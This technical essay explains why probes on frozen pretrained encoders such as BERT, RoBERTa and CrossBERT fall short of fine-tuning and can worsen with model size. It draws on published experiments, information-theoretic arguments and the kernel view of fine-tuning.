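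Equal tuning effort can lead to different settings, because a new head starts from random values and usually needs large steps, while a pretrained encoder needs small ones. Griffiths and Musolesi accordingly used a learning rate 25 to 100 times higher for the probe than for fine-tuning. Wu and colleagues trained both models at 0.00002, a typical rate for fine-tuning, and did not tune it for the probes. Their syntactic probe could still learn a good deal over its roughly 50,000 updates, but part of the 13.5-point gap could come from incomplete training, and they report no run at a higher rate to test this. A similar problem arises when different people tune the two models. Peters and colleagues tuned the frozen BERT themselves but took most of the fine-tuned scores from BERT's developers.

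Repeated runs with different random seeds show how much of a gap could be due to chance. The gaps in RoBERTa and in Griffiths and Musolesi's models are many times larger than the variation between runs. For the 18.9-million-parameter model, the gap is 20.2 points with a standard deviation of 0.6. But these runs vary only the training on the labelled task, and all start from the same pretrained model. Griffiths and Musolesi pretrained one model of each size, and Wu and colleagues used the one published RoBERTa of each size. The repeated runs therefore give good estimates of the gap for a particular pretrained model, but much weaker estimates of how the gap differs between sizes, because that difference could also reflect chance variation in pretraining.

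## Why frozen accuracy can stay flat or fall from base to large models

A larger encoder usually predicts missing words better than a smaller one and scores higher after fine-tuning. But a probe on the frozen larger model may be no more accurate, or even less accurate. RoBERTa-large, for example, parses slightly better than RoBERTa-base after fine-tuning, but 3 to 4 points worse when both are frozen. This is puzzling if the extra parameters hold extra linguistic knowledge.

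Two published models are too few to establish a trend. Dervishi and colleagues provide better evidence because they pretrained a series of encoders of increasing size and probed each one.

### A sweep over eight sizes

The series consists of eight BERT-style encoders with up-to-date components. They range from 77 million parameters, with 12 layers and 576-dimensional hidden states, to 1.21 billion parameters, with 33 layers and 1,664-dimensional hidden states. All were trained to predict masked tokens in web text, with 20% of the tokens masked. The amount of text increased with model size, from 6.6 billion to 142 billion tokens. Each model was trained on slightly more text than Dervishi and colleagues consider most efficient for its size, so they rule out undertraining as the cause of any decline.

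They probed the encoders on eight tasks from GLUE, a standard benchmark of language understanding. For each sentence or pair of sentences, they averaged the last layer's vectors over all tokens. One probe was a ridge regression trained on at most 10,000 labelled examples per task. The other had no weights to train and gave each text the most common label among the training texts with the closest vectors.

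Frozen accuracy dropped sharply at the largest sizes, and the two largest encoders did worse than the smallest. The drop began at different sizes for different tasks, and on MNLI only the largest model's accuracy fell. Dervishi and colleagues compared frozen and fully trained encoders at each size on MTEB, a benchmark for vectors that represent whole texts. Larger models helped under full training, while the frozen scores were about 15 points lower.

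They also trained a separate BERT with 239 million parameters on 50 billion tokens. It averaged 86.4 on GLUE after fine-tuning and 67.4 with the encoder frozen. Two 1.2-billion-parameter runs with different training settings averaged 63.0 and 64.6 frozen.

| Frozen score | 239M | 1.2B, first run | 1.2B, other settings | 2B, other settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference (MNLI) | 58.6 | 60.3 | 59.6 | 69.9 |
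| Inference (RTE) | 59.9 | 60.3 | 63.9 | 68.6 |
| Question and answer (QNLI) | 74.8 | 78.6 | 81.3 | 84.9 |
| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 77.7 | 73.5 | 76.6 | 77.6 |
| Paraphrase (MRPC) | 76.7 | 70.8 | 72.3 | 77.9 |
| Similarity (STS-B) | 79.5 | 70.1 | 71.6 | 79.1 |
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 84.9 | 71.2 | 79.7 | 79.6 |
| Acceptability (CoLA) | 27.4 | 19.3 | 12.3 | 40.1 |
| Average | 67.4 | 63.0 | 64.6 | 72.2 |

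The averages combine gains on some tasks with losses on others. Both 1.2-billion-parameter runs beat the smaller model on the two inference tasks and on matching questions to answers. In the second run, acceptability, the task that most directly tests grammar, accounts for 15.1 of the 22.2 points lost across the eight tasks. Without it, the average falls only from 73.2 to 72.1. Acceptability does not explain most of the decline in the first run, which also lost many points on sentiment and similarity.

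The 239-million-parameter model differs from the 1.2-billion one in more than parameter count. It has nearly as many layers, 28 compared with 33, but they are less than half as wide. It also trained on about 209 tokens per parameter, compared with 117 for the larger model.

### Frozen and fine-tuned scores rank models differently

Dervishi and colleagues also list results for encoders from other groups. ModernBERT and NeoBERT are recent masked-word models, trained with roughly 70 and 40 times as much computation as the 239-million-parameter BERT. DeBERTaV3 and Electra were instead trained to classify every token as original or replaced, after a small generator had swapped some words for plausible alternatives. Electra and CrossBERT, a variant described below, come from the same experiments as that BERT. CoLA scores are again correlations, so guessing gives about 0.

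| Encoder | Parameters | GLUE fine-tuned | GLUE frozen | Gap | CoLA fine-tuned | CoLA frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTaV3 | 304M | 91.4 | 81.3 | 10.1 | 75.3 | 67.1 |
| ModernBERT | 352M | 90.5 | 71.2 | 19.3 | 71.4 | 40.7 |
| NeoBERT | 198M | 88.8 | 58.7 | 30.1 | 64.8 | 10.1 |
| Electra | 258M | 87.8 | 76.9 | 10.9 | 71.0 | 58.8 |
| CrossBERT | 279M | 86.6 | 73.8 | 12.8 | 65.5 | 47.9 |
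| BERT | 239M | 86.4 | 67.4 | 19.0 | 63.0 | 27.4 |

NeoBERT ranks third of the six encoders after fine-tuning and last when frozen. Of the 15 pairs of encoders, 5 change order between the two tests. On acceptability, NeoBERT beats BERT by 1.8 points after fine-tuning and trails it by 17.3 when frozen. Although NeoBERT fine-tunes to about the same level as the others, a researcher with only the frozen scores would conclude that it had learned almost nothing about grammaticality.

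The fine-tuned scores of the outside models come from their developers, some of whom may have tuned more carefully than others, so small differences in that column mean little. The frozen differences are much too large for this to matter.

DeBERTaV3 and Electra have the best frozen scores on acceptability (CoLA). Their pretraining may favour them here because it involves spotting words that don't belong in a sentence, which is close to judging whether the sentence is well formed. *UltraBERT* treats CoLA as a confounder, so it leaves the task out of its own comparison of the two kinds of pretraining.

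### Specialization in reconstructing words

Dervishi and colleagues propose that BERT's last layers specialize in reconstructing masked tokens. BERT uses the same layers to represent the text and to predict the missing tokens, so the final vectors may keep the local details that identify a word and lose more general properties of the sentence. A larger model with a lower loss would then be better at reconstructing tokens, which a probe for acceptability or sentiment doesn't require.

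*UltraBERT* offers some evidence that better word prediction doesn't guarantee better results, even when fine-tuning can adapt all the parameters. Two of its encoders trained on 8.8 trillion tokens. Their pretraining loss kept falling throughout, but their fine-tuned scores stopped improving after 1 to 2 trillion tokens.

If the problem lies in the last few layers, a probe on earlier layers should avoid it. Dervishi and colleagues tried this on models of two sizes.

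| Layer probed | 239M (28 layers) | 1.21B (33 layers) |
|---|---|---|
| Last | 67.4 | 64.6 |
| One before the last | 68.5 | 65.8 |
| Two before | 69.5 | 65.0 |
| Three before | 70.2 | 65.9 |
| 20th | 68.7 | 66.6 |

Both models score 2 to 3 points higher at their best layer than at their last, so the last layer does lose something. But the larger model still trails the smaller one, by 2.8 points at the last layer and by 3.6 points when each model uses its best layer. Specialization confined to the top of the network can therefore explain only a small part of the gap between frozen and fine-tuned accuracy, and none of the difference between these two sizes. Specialization that affects most of the network remains a possible explanation.

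CrossBERT tests the account by changing the architecture. Its encoder receives only the unmasked tokens. A separate predictor, about a quarter as deep, receives placeholders for the missing tokens, along with their positions, and must predict the tokens by attending to the encoder's final vectors. Dervishi and colleagues probe only the encoder.

CrossBERT's fine-tuned score is nearly the same as BERT's (86.6 and 86.4), but its frozen score is 6.4 points higher. Its frozen score also rises with size, from 73.8 at 279 million parameters to 81.0 at about 1.2 billion, and from 47.9 to 61.0 on acceptability. Moving reconstruction out of the encoder appears to make much more information available to a linear probe, especially in large models.

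CrossBERT also masks 50% of the tokens, compared with BERT's 20%, and predicts every token by using each half of the text to reconstruct the other, but neither change explains its advantage. CrossBERT scores 73.8 with 20% masking and 73.1 with 50%, and predicting both halves adds only 0.7 points. Raising the masking rate from 20% to 40% lowers the ordinary BERT's frozen average from 67.4 to 61.0.

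### The vectors that pretraining leaves out

Removing the mask symbol from the encoder's input may matter as much as adding a predictor. *Representation Deficiency in Masked Language Modeling* (Meng, Krishnan and colleagues, 2023) argues that masked-word pretraining reserves some dimensions of the hidden states for the mask symbol. Text for probing or fine-tuning contains no mask symbols, so those dimensions go largely unused.

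They measured this with the effective rank, which is the smallest number k for which

(σ₁² + … + σₖ²) / (σ₁² + … + σ_d²) ≥ 0.9

Here d is the width of the hidden states, and σ₁ to σ_d are the singular values of a matrix of hidden states, from largest to smallest. In other words, k dimensions capture 90% of the variation. Meng and colleagues ran 5 million tokens through RoBERTa-base twice, once with 15% of them masked and once unmasked. The effective rank was generally lower without the masks, and the difference was greatest in the deeper layers.

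The deeper layers need these dimensions because every mask symbol enters the network with the same token vector, but by the last layer its hidden state must be specific enough to pick one word from the whole vocabulary. Meng and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified attention-only network, some of the space used by mask symbols must lie outside the space used by real words.

They then compared several ways of pretraining a base-sized encoder. Their decoder has a role similar to CrossBERT's predictor, and they discard it before fine-tuning.

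| Pretraining | GLUE fine-tuned |
|---|---|
| Mask symbols in the encoder, no decoder | 85.2 |
| Mask symbols in the encoder, decoder added | 85.1 |
| Random words instead of mask symbols | 85.1 |
| Mask symbols in the encoder, but the decoder does not receive their vectors | 85.9 |
| No mask symbols in the encoder, decoder added | 86.1 |

A decoder alone doesn't help. In the fourth version, the encoder still receives mask symbols but no longer has to turn them into predictions, which achieves 0.7 of the 0.9 points gained by removing the symbols entirely. This result fits both accounts, because the change frees the encoder from reconstruction and also removes the reason to reserve dimensions for masks. However, these are small differences in fine-tuned scores at a single model size, and frozen scores could respond differently.

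The number of dimensions an encoder uses probably does not determine its accuracy by itself. *UltraBERT* describes an encoder trained with an extra term that spread its vectors over more dimensions. The extra term improved document retrieval but lowered the encoder's fine-tuned GLUE score.

Poor frozen scores may have a more direct cause in the loss function. In BERT's last layer, the vector of an unmasked word feeds no later layer and is almost never used for a prediction, so pretraining does little to make it useful. BERT's original procedure does leave a few of the words to be predicted unmasked, but Meng and colleagues consider this signal scarce. A probe on ordinary text reads the last-layer vectors of unmasked words, so a larger BERT can become better at filling in masks without improving the vectors the probe reads.

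CrossBERT's predictor, by contrast, takes as input the encoder's final vector for every unmasked word. Electra's loss also covers every token, and Electra scores 76.9 frozen without a separate predictor. This suggests that, at least for GLUE, using the final vectors in pretraining matters more than having a two-part architecture. Dervishi and colleagues give more weight to the architecture because Electra's frozen average on MTEB is only 22.4, compared with CrossBERT's 53.6.

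Still, unused final vectors can't be the whole explanation, because the 1.21-billion-parameter BERT improves by only 1.2 points one layer down, where other tokens do attend to the vectors of ordinary words.

### Unstable pretraining

Problems in pretraining the large models may also explain part of the decline. Dervishi and colleagues saw instability and sudden jumps in the loss when they pretrained larger BERTs. At the billion-parameter scale, they tried other random seeds, learning rates and batch sizes, but none prevented the decline. However, Electra's frozen score at the same scale rose from 66.5 in one run to 80.4 after they adjusted its settings, so a low score at this size can reflect a bad run rather than a limit of the design.

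Their 2-billion-parameter BERT provides similar evidence. Trained with different settings, it scored 72.2 frozen, 4.8 points more than the 239-million-parameter model, and 40.1 on acceptability. Frozen accuracy therefore doesn't have to keep falling as BERT grows, although Dervishi and colleagues describe every trend in their results as monotonic. The remaining finding is weaker but still surprising, because the 2-billion-parameter BERT does slightly worse than a CrossBERT with 279 million parameters and almost 9 points worse than the one with 1.2 billion.

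### Width, layers and ceilings

Other explanations concern the probe and the task instead of pretraining. A larger encoder has wider hidden states, so a linear probe has more weights to estimate from the same labels. For ordinary least squares with d weights, n examples and label noise of variance σ², the expected extra error on new data is roughly

σ² d / (n − d)

With the 8,500 acceptability judgments, this added error is about 0.10σ² for vectors of 768 numbers and 0.24σ² for vectors of 1,664. Ridge regression reduces it, but a wider encoder can still need more labels to reach the same accuracy.

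Width can't explain the main result, because the largest CrossBERT in the comparison, with 1,920-dimensional hidden states, is wider than the corresponding BERT and still scores over 16 points higher with the same probe. A lack of labels is also unlikely to explain RoBERTa-large's low parsing scores, since that probe had nearly a million labelled words.

A fixed choice of layer can also put a larger model at a disadvantage. *Layer by Layer* (2025) compares all layers of three language models on MTEB tasks and finds that some intermediate layer beats the last one on nearly every task. The average improvement ranges from 2% to 16%, and the best layer is often near the middle. Dervishi and colleagues tested only the top few layers and the 20th, so a middle layer they didn't test may work better in the 1.21-billion-parameter model.

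Some tasks leave little room for improvement. If a probe on the base model identifies 98% of inflections, a larger model can add at most 2 points. This ceiling explains some flat results but no declines. It also doesn't apply to acceptability, where BERT scores 27.4 frozen and 63.0 fine-tuned.

Larger models may instead spread information across more dimensions or tokens, or encode it in combinations that a linear probe can't separate. Dervishi and colleagues acknowledge that averaging the token vectors probably lowers accuracy, and that a probe with attention could do better. Their frozen MTEB test used such a probe, made of a few trainable transformer blocks that attend to all the token vectors. The 239-million-parameter BERT still scored only 42.1, compared with 53.9 when the whole encoder was trainable. At least for this kind of task, combining the tokens more flexibly isn't enough to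 match full fine-tuning.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

A good experiment would pretrain base and large encoders several times each on the same text, then fine-tune them all on the same linguistic tasks. The base model's frozen score on these tasks should be well below its fine-tuned score, so that the larger model's frozen score has room to rise. Researchers could then change one thing at a time to test whether the larger model's frozen score recovers.

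| Explanation | Change to make | Result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction in the encoder | Give both sizes a separate predictor, but keep the mask symbols in the encoder | The large model gains more than the base model |
| Dimensions reserved for masks | Remove the mask symbols as well | The large model gains further |
| Too many weights for the labels | Reduce both sets of vectors to the same width, or add labels | The difference between sizes shrinks |
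| Fixed choice of layer | Probe every layer, and a learned mixture of layers | The large model is better at its best layer |
| Information in a less accessible form | Use multilayer probes and probes with attention, each with a control task | The large model improves more on the real task than on the control |
| Unstable pretraining | Compare several pretraining runs at each size | Scores vary between runs as much as between sizes |

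The explanations are compatible, so several rows could turn out positive. The design would also need random-encoder baselines at each size, because a wider network can give a probe more features to use even without training. The published studies cover parts of this design, but none combines repeated pretraining with probes on every layer at both sizes.

### Evidence that frozen accuracy can rise with size

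Frozen scores sometimes rise with model size, as they did for Griffiths and Musolesi's small decoder-only models. Koto, Lau and Baldwin (2021), in *Discourse Probing of Pretrained Language Models*, found a slight improvement from BERT-base to BERT-large when they tested discourse, or how sentences connect to form a text. Their seven tasks included putting shuffled sentences in order, choosing a connecting word such as "although", and picking the right ending for a four-sentence story.

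Koto and colleagues trained a multilayer probe on every layer. The base and large models showed very similar patterns across layers, with the large model a little ahead. That lead is weak evidence that BERT-large encodes more about discourse, because its wider hidden states also gave its probe more capacity, and the study had no control tasks to separate the two effects.

*Holmes* covers a much wider range, with 208 datasets and linear probes trained on the last layer of 59 language models. To study size, Waldis, Perlitz and colleagues compared five versions of Pythia, which is decoder-only, and eight of T5, which has an encoder and a decoder. Results on morphology and syntax jumped once Pythia passed 0.5 billion parameters and T5 passed 1 billion, then improved slowly. Results on semantics, reasoning and discourse improved more steadily.

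Pythia is the more relevant of the two because, like BERT, it uses one stack of layers both to represent text and to predict words. Its last layer also feeds directly into word prediction, so specialization in prediction doesn't always prevent frozen scores from rising. Unlike BERT, Pythia predicts a next token from every position, so its pretraining uses the final vector of every word.

Two features of the benchmark make it hard to tell how large the improvement is. Waldis and colleagues report a mean winning rate, which is how often a model beats the others. A model that is consistently better by half a point can have a high winning rate, so a large increase in winning rate need not mean a large increase in accuracy. They also checked selectivity only on models with 10 to 200 million parameters, to save computation. Since linear probes can memorize more on wider encoders, some of the larger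 models' success could come from memorization by the probes.

*Derivational Probing* (2025) compares syntax in BERT-base and BERT-large using a structural probe, which recovers syntactic trees from distances between words. The probe is applied to simple sentences from Wikipedia and receives a learned mixture of all layers up to a given one. Model size makes little difference to the recovered trees. In both models, the share of correct links rises through the lower layers and levels off around the middle, though it rises slightly more slowly in BERT-large.

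The study also calculates the expected layer, an average that shows where the improvement takes place:

E = Σ ℓ (S(ℓ) − S(ℓ−1)) / Σ (S(ℓ) − S(ℓ−1))

S(ℓ) is the score using all layers up to ℓ. If the score rose by 20 points at layer 1 and by 10 at layer 2, the expected layer would be (1 × 20 + 2 × 10) / 30, or 1.33. Expected layers are only slightly higher in BERT-large than in BERT-base, although BERT-large has twice as many layers. BERT-large therefore builds the tree in a smaller fraction of its layers, and more layers separate the finished tree from the output. Comparing the two models at their last layers, or at the same relative depth, can miss this difference.

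BERT-large also did no better than BERT-base in a test without a probe. The models had to give a higher probability to "The senators behind the brilliant architect avoid spicy dishes" than to the same sentence with "avoids". BERT-base chose correctly in 984 of 1,000 such pairs and BERT-large in 983. The result is flat because both models are already close to a perfect score.

*Derivational Probing* suggests that BERT-base tends to fail when it connects the subject and verb too early, before the subject phrase is complete, and BERT-large when it connects them too late. This difference is only a hypothesis, because the analysis covers just 16 errors from one model and 17 from the other.

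### What flat frozen accuracy implies

Probe accuracy often improves with size in decoder-only models, and BERT-large is about equal to BERT-base on simple syntax. The steepest declines come from masked-word encoders whose pretraining was unstable. These results therefore don't support a general rule that probes work less well on larger models. Outside language, *LaBraM at Scale* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models of brain recordings, where larger size improves full fine-tuning more consistently than linear probing.

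A flat frozen score shows that, with that layer, probe and set of labels, the extra parameters added no linearly readable information about the task. Pretraining optimizes an encoder to predict words, and a larger encoder can use its extra capacity for that without making linguistic categories easier for a probe to read from its vectors. A larger model with the same frozen score may therefore encode more linguistic information than the smaller one, or no more, and the score alone isn't enough to determine which.

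## What fine-tuning can reach that a probe cannot

A gap between frozen and fine-tuned accuracy can have several causes, and its size is not enough to identify which one is responsible. In a hypothetical example, three encoders are each tested on a task with two equally common labels. For each encoder, a linear probe on the last layer scores 50%, which is chance, and full fine-tuning with the same kind of head scores 100%. All three have the same 50-point gap, but they differ in what they had learned before fine-tuning.

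### A product of two features

Suppose the hidden state contains two independent numbers, a and b, each +1 or −1. For example, a could be +1 when the subject is plural, and b could be +1 when the verb is plural. The label y is the product ab, which is +1 when subject and verb agree.

A linear probe computes z = w₁a + w₂b + c and turns z into a probability for y = +1. When all three weights are zero, the gradient of the loss depends only on the averages of ya, yb and y over the sentences. Since a² = b² = 1, these are the averages of b, a and ab, and all of them are zero. The loss is convex, so no other weights can do better, and the trained probe gives every sentence a probability of 1/2. (A straight line could put three of the four combinations on the correct side, but the usual loss gives training no reason to find it.)

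A probe with two hidden units solves the task exactly, because

ab = max(0, a + b) + max(0, −a − b) − 1

Fine-tuning can reach the same solution inside the encoder. The feed-forward part of the last layer also has hidden units, so training can make it compute ab and add the result to the hidden state, where a linear head can read it.

A multilayer probe on the same hidden state identifies this case. Its score of 100% shows that a and b were both present, but not that the encoder had compared them, since the probe did the multiplication.

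### A feature that the last layer removes

Now suppose the label is b itself. Layer 11 of a 12-layer encoder represents b clearly, but layer 12 adds −b to the running sum and cancels it. Pretraining could produce such a layer if b helps the middle of the network but interferes with predicting the word. Every probe on the last layer then performs at chance, however many hidden units it has. Fine-tuning can recover b just by weakening the −b term.

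A linear probe scores 100% at layer 11 and 50% at layer 12, so the encoder had computed the feature before any training on labels. A researcher should therefore probe every layer in this case.

### A rule that no layer computes

In the last example, each sentence is labelled by whether its first and last words begin with the same letter. Comparing these letters does little to help an encoder predict words, so suppose that no layer compares them. Linear and multilayer probes would then both score 50% on the pooled vector from every layer. With enough labelled sentences, fine-tuning can train the attention layers to combine information about the two words and the feed-forward layers to compare their first letters.

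| | Linear probe, last layer | Multilayer probe, last layer | Linear probe, best layer | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product of two features | 50 | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| Feature removed by the last layer | 50 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| Rule that no layer computes | 50 | 50 | 50 | 100 |

A failed probe is weak evidence that a feature is absent, because a different probe might have found it. The letter rule therefore needs another measurement: training all the parameters of an untrained encoder of the same design on the same labels. Griffiths and Musolesi's emergence scores lack this baseline. If this encoder also reaches 100%, the labels were enough to learn the rule from. If it scores lower, pretraining helped, though perhaps only by supplying the spelling of the words and not the comparison between them.

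### The sentence already contains the information

Hewitt and Liang observed that a large enough probe can learn any task. This holds even for the letter rule, if the probe receives the vectors of all the tokens. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, by Pimentel and colleagues, turns this observation into a general argument about what probes can show.

Let S be a sentence, R its hidden states and T the label. The mutual information between label and hidden states is

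I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

where H(T) is the uncertainty about the label in bits and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains for an ideal predictor that sees R. The encoder computes R from S and from nothing else. By the data-processing inequality, a computation on data cannot add information about anything outside the data, so

I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S)

If no two sentences share the same hidden states, one could in principle recover the sentence from its hidden states, so they contain exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence does.

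The same reasoning applies to the fine-tuned encoder, which is still a function of the sentence. If its hidden states are also unique, they have the same mutual information with the label as before, and so do those of an untrained encoder. The gap in mutual information is then zero, even though fine-tuning raises the score.

The argument depends on different sentences having different hidden states. Pimentel and colleagues argue that two sentences are extremely unlikely to share one, because there are only countably many sentences but uncountably many vectors. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove uniqueness for decoder-only models in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*. A transformer's output is a real-analytic function of its parameters, which is a strong form of smoothness. For any two different inputs, the parameter settings that give both the same final vector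 therefore form a set of measure zero, which random initialisation avoids with probability one. They also prove that gradient descent does not move the parameters into that set. In billions of comparisons on six language models, they found no two inputs with the same vector.

Nikolaou and colleagues also recover the input from the hidden states of a single layer. Their algorithm tries vocabulary tokens in the first position until one reproduces the observed vector, keeps that token, and moves to the next position. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), a later study of the same problem, likewise places the difficulty in computing the answer efficiently, since only one answer is correct.

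These results imply that, in exact arithmetic, a real decoder-only model almost never completely erases the feature b from the example. If b seems to have been removed, it is more likely still present, but so faint or so mixed up with other properties of the sentence that an ordinary probe cannot separate it.

Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers estimating mutual information should always use the most accurate probe they can train, because a weaker one only gives a looser estimate. But a perfect probe would reveal facts about the language and nothing about the encoder. They accept that BERT may make syntax easier to extract, but they treat ease of extraction as a different property and leave others to define it.

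Their experiments show why such a definition is necessary. They compared multilingual BERT with fastText, a table of word vectors that ignore context, and trained 50 probes for each estimate to find a good one. In Turkish, uncertainty about a word's part of speech starts at 3.03 bits. The best probe on BERT reduced it to 0.36 bits, and the best on fastText reduced it to 0.23. In theory, BERT's vectors must be at least as informative as fastText's, because they identify the word as well as its context. But with 38,000 training words, the probe could not extract all of that information.

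### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, offer a definition that takes the limits of the predictor into account. They begin with a predictive family V, the set of all predictors that someone is allowed to use, such as all linear classifiers. The remaining uncertainty about a label Y, given an input X, is the lowest average loss that any member of the family achieves:

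H_V(Y | X) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f[x](y)]

Here f[x](y) is the probability that the predictor f gives to the correct label y after seeing x. The usable information is the reduction in uncertainty that X brings about:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

The symbol ∅ stands for no input. The family V must also contain predictors that ignore the input, so that seeing X can never make predictions worse. If V contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information.

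For smaller families of predictors, the data-processing inequality no longer holds. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which has the same mutual information with any label as the original text because unlimited computation could decrypt it. But a program that classifies ordinary text can't use the message until it is decrypted, so decryption creates usable information. An encoder layer can likewise create information that a linear probe can use.

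In the product example, the best linear predictor has a loss of 1 bit with or without the hidden state, so the state holds 0 bits of usable information for linear probes but 1 bit for probes with two hidden units. More generally, *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes how a representation that encodes a label in a highly nonlinear form can have high total information but little usable information.

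The gap now has a natural expression. Both tests predict labels from sentences, but with different families of predictors. Let h(s; θ) be the vector that an encoder with parameters θ computes for sentence s, and θ₀ the pretrained parameters. With a linear head W, the families are

P = { softmax(W h(s; θ₀)) : any W }

F = { softmax(W h(s; θ)) : any W, any θ that fine-tuning can reach from θ₀ }

If the head has a bias term, both families can ignore the sentence and predict any fixed distribution of labels. The terms without an input are then equal and cancel, which leaves

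I_F(S → Y) − I_P(S → Y) = H_P(Y | S) − H_F(Y | S)

This difference is never negative because F contains P. Measured gaps are sometimes negative, as with Glot500-m on Arabic questions, because training does not always find the best member of a family. The formula also measures loss in bits, while most studies measure accuracy, and loss and accuracy need not change in proportion.

*Data Checklist* (2024) notes that models fine-tuned without any frozen parameters meet the definition of a predictive family. But if θ can take any value, F contains every function that the architecture can compute, so a pretrained and an untrained encoder would have the same F and differ only in P. F therefore has to be restricted to functions "that fine-tuning can reach". Which functions those are depends on the labels, the optimiser and the number of updates, so usable information makes the gap precise only relative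 to a training procedure.

The extra measurements from the three examples fit into the same formula. A researcher can place a third family Q between the two, such as multilayer probes on the last layer, and split the gap:

H_P − H_F = (H_P − H_Q) + (H_Q − H_F)

For the product, the first bracket is 1 bit and the second is 0. For the letter rule, it is the other way round.

To compare layers, *Conditional probing* (2021) provides a related measure. It estimates how much usable information a representation adds to a baseline B:

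I_V(h → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, h)

One probe receives B and a vector of zeros, and the other receives B and h. If B is the last layer and h is layer 11, layer 11 adds 1 bit for a linear probe in the example of the removed feature and none in the other two examples.

### Fine-tuning as a larger linear probe

None of this describes how fine-tuning gets from θ₀ to a better encoder. The first-order approximation for small training steps does. For a change Δ in the parameters, it is

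f(x; θ + Δ) ≈ f(x; θ) + ∇f(x; θ)ᵀΔ

The gradient ∇f(x; θ) contains one number per parameter, which measures how much a small change in that parameter changes the output for input x. At the pretrained parameters, the gradient is a fixed vector for each sentence, like a hidden state. On this view, fine-tuning trains a linear classifier with the gradient as its input and Δ as its weights. For RoBERTa-base, the gradient has about 125 million numbers, whereas a single hidden state used by a probe has 768.

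The two inputs are closely related. For a task with two labels and a linear head w, the output is f = w · h(x; θ). Its gradient has two blocks:

∂f/∂w = h(x; θ)

∂f/∂θ = J(x)ᵀw

J(x) is the matrix of derivatives of the hidden state with respect to the encoder's parameters. The head's block is the hidden state itself. Substituting both blocks gives

f(x; w + Δw, θ + Δθ) ≈ w · h(x) + h(x) · Δw + (J(x)ᵀw) · Δθ

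A probe keeps the encoder's weights fixed (Δθ = 0), so it can only use the middle term, while fine-tuning uses all the terms. In *Gradients as Features for Deep Representation Learning*, Mu, Liang and Li (2020) built a linear classifier of this type, which takes both the activations and the gradients of a pretrained network as input.

A small version of the product example shows what the second block can contribute. Suppose the last layer has a hidden unit that computes max(0, a + b), but pretraining has left its outgoing weight u at zero. The hidden state is then (a, b, u · max(0, a + b)), whose third entry is always zero. A probe sees only a and b and fails. The gradient with respect to u, however, is w₃ · max(0, a + b), where w₃ is the head's weight on the third entry. A linear classifier can build the label from this, because

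ab = 2 max(0, a + b) − a − b − 1

Fine-tuning can succeed by strengthening one connection to a unit the encoder already has, even though no linear probe on the hidden state could detect that unit.

If w₃ is zero, this gradient is zero. The whole encoder block, J(x)ᵀw, is likewise zero when the head starts at zero, so fine-tuning is initially the same as probing to first order. In practice, fine-tuning still works because the first update moves the head away from zero, and the encoder then begins to receive gradients. The encoder's contribution to the change in output comes from the product of the two changes, Δwᵀ J(x) Δθ, which the first-order approximation leaves out.

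Tomihari and Sato measured the size of the two blocks in RoBERTa-base on the inference dataset CB. They worked with the neural tangent kernel, which compares two inputs by the dot product of their gradients:

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′) = h(x) · h(x′) + wᵀJ(x)J(x′)ᵀw

A classifier can work from these comparisons alone, without handling millions of weights. With an ordinary random head, the encoder's term changed the outputs by only 20% as much as the total change. After head-first training made the head about 26 times larger, the encoder's term accounted for almost all of the change.

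The accuracy of kernel classifiers followed the same pattern. Test accuracy was 79.2% with the hidden-state term alone. With both terms, it was 79.8% for the random head and 86.3% for the trained one. CB is so small that the last improvement amounts to about four answers.

### How well the approximation describes language models

In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) tested the first-order view on RoBERTa-base with 14 tasks, mostly using 16 or 64 training examples per label. Their main experiments used prompts instead of a new head. For example, they followed each film review with "It was" and a mask symbol, then compared the probabilities of "great" and "terrible" at the mask.

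They first tested whether a classifier that uses only the pretrained gradients can do the task. On 12 of the 14 tasks, it consistently reached at least 90% of the fine-tuned accuracy. This shows that the gradients contain enough information for those tasks, but not that fine-tuning uses them in this way. To test whether it does, they put the actual parameter change into the first-order formula and scored its predictions. The last column of the table below is calculated from their averages.

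| Task, 64 examples per label | Before fine-tuning | First-order prediction | Fine-tuned | Share of the gain reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 79.0 | 88.6 | 89.3 | 93% |
| Sentiment (MR) | 71.9 | 85.0 | 86.0 | 93% |
| Sentiment, five grades (SST-5) | 32.6 | 42.9 | 48.5 | 65% |
| Question and answer (QNLI) | 51.2 | 60.4 | 74.2 | 40% |
| Inference (MNLI) | 48.1 | 55.1 | 67.9 | 35% |
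| Inference (SNLI) | 49.8 | 56.9 | 76.9 | 26% |

The approximation explains nearly all of the improvement on two-way sentiment classification but only a quarter to two-fifths of it on tasks that relate two sentences. Malladi and colleagues count 8 of the 14 tasks as consistently showing first-order behaviour. Their standard is lenient, since the approximation only has to reproduce half the gain and the gradients can change slightly during training.

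Their theory predicts a good fit when the pretrained model can nearly solve the task as a fill-in-the-blank exercise, so little has to change. They blame most of the failures on awkward prompts. In MNLI, for instance, the model has to link two sentences with "Maybe", which is often ungrammatical. They still find the inference tasks puzzling, because the pretrained model does much better than chance on MNLI and SNLI before any fine-tuning.

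The gradient classifier matches fine-tuning less closely with a new head than with a prompt, and most studies of linguistic knowledge measure the gap with a new head. On SST-2 with 64 examples per label, it trailed fine-tuning by 0.5 points with the prompt and 7.9 with a new head. On MNLI with 512 examples per label, it trailed by 11.0 points with the prompt and 20.2 with a new head. A small random head cannot explain the worse fit, because the new-head runs started from the weights of a trained probe. More examples also made the fit worse with the new head on MNLI, where the shortfall was 7.4 points at 64 examples per label. Studies of parsing use tens of thousands of labelled sentences, so the approximation could be poorer still for them.

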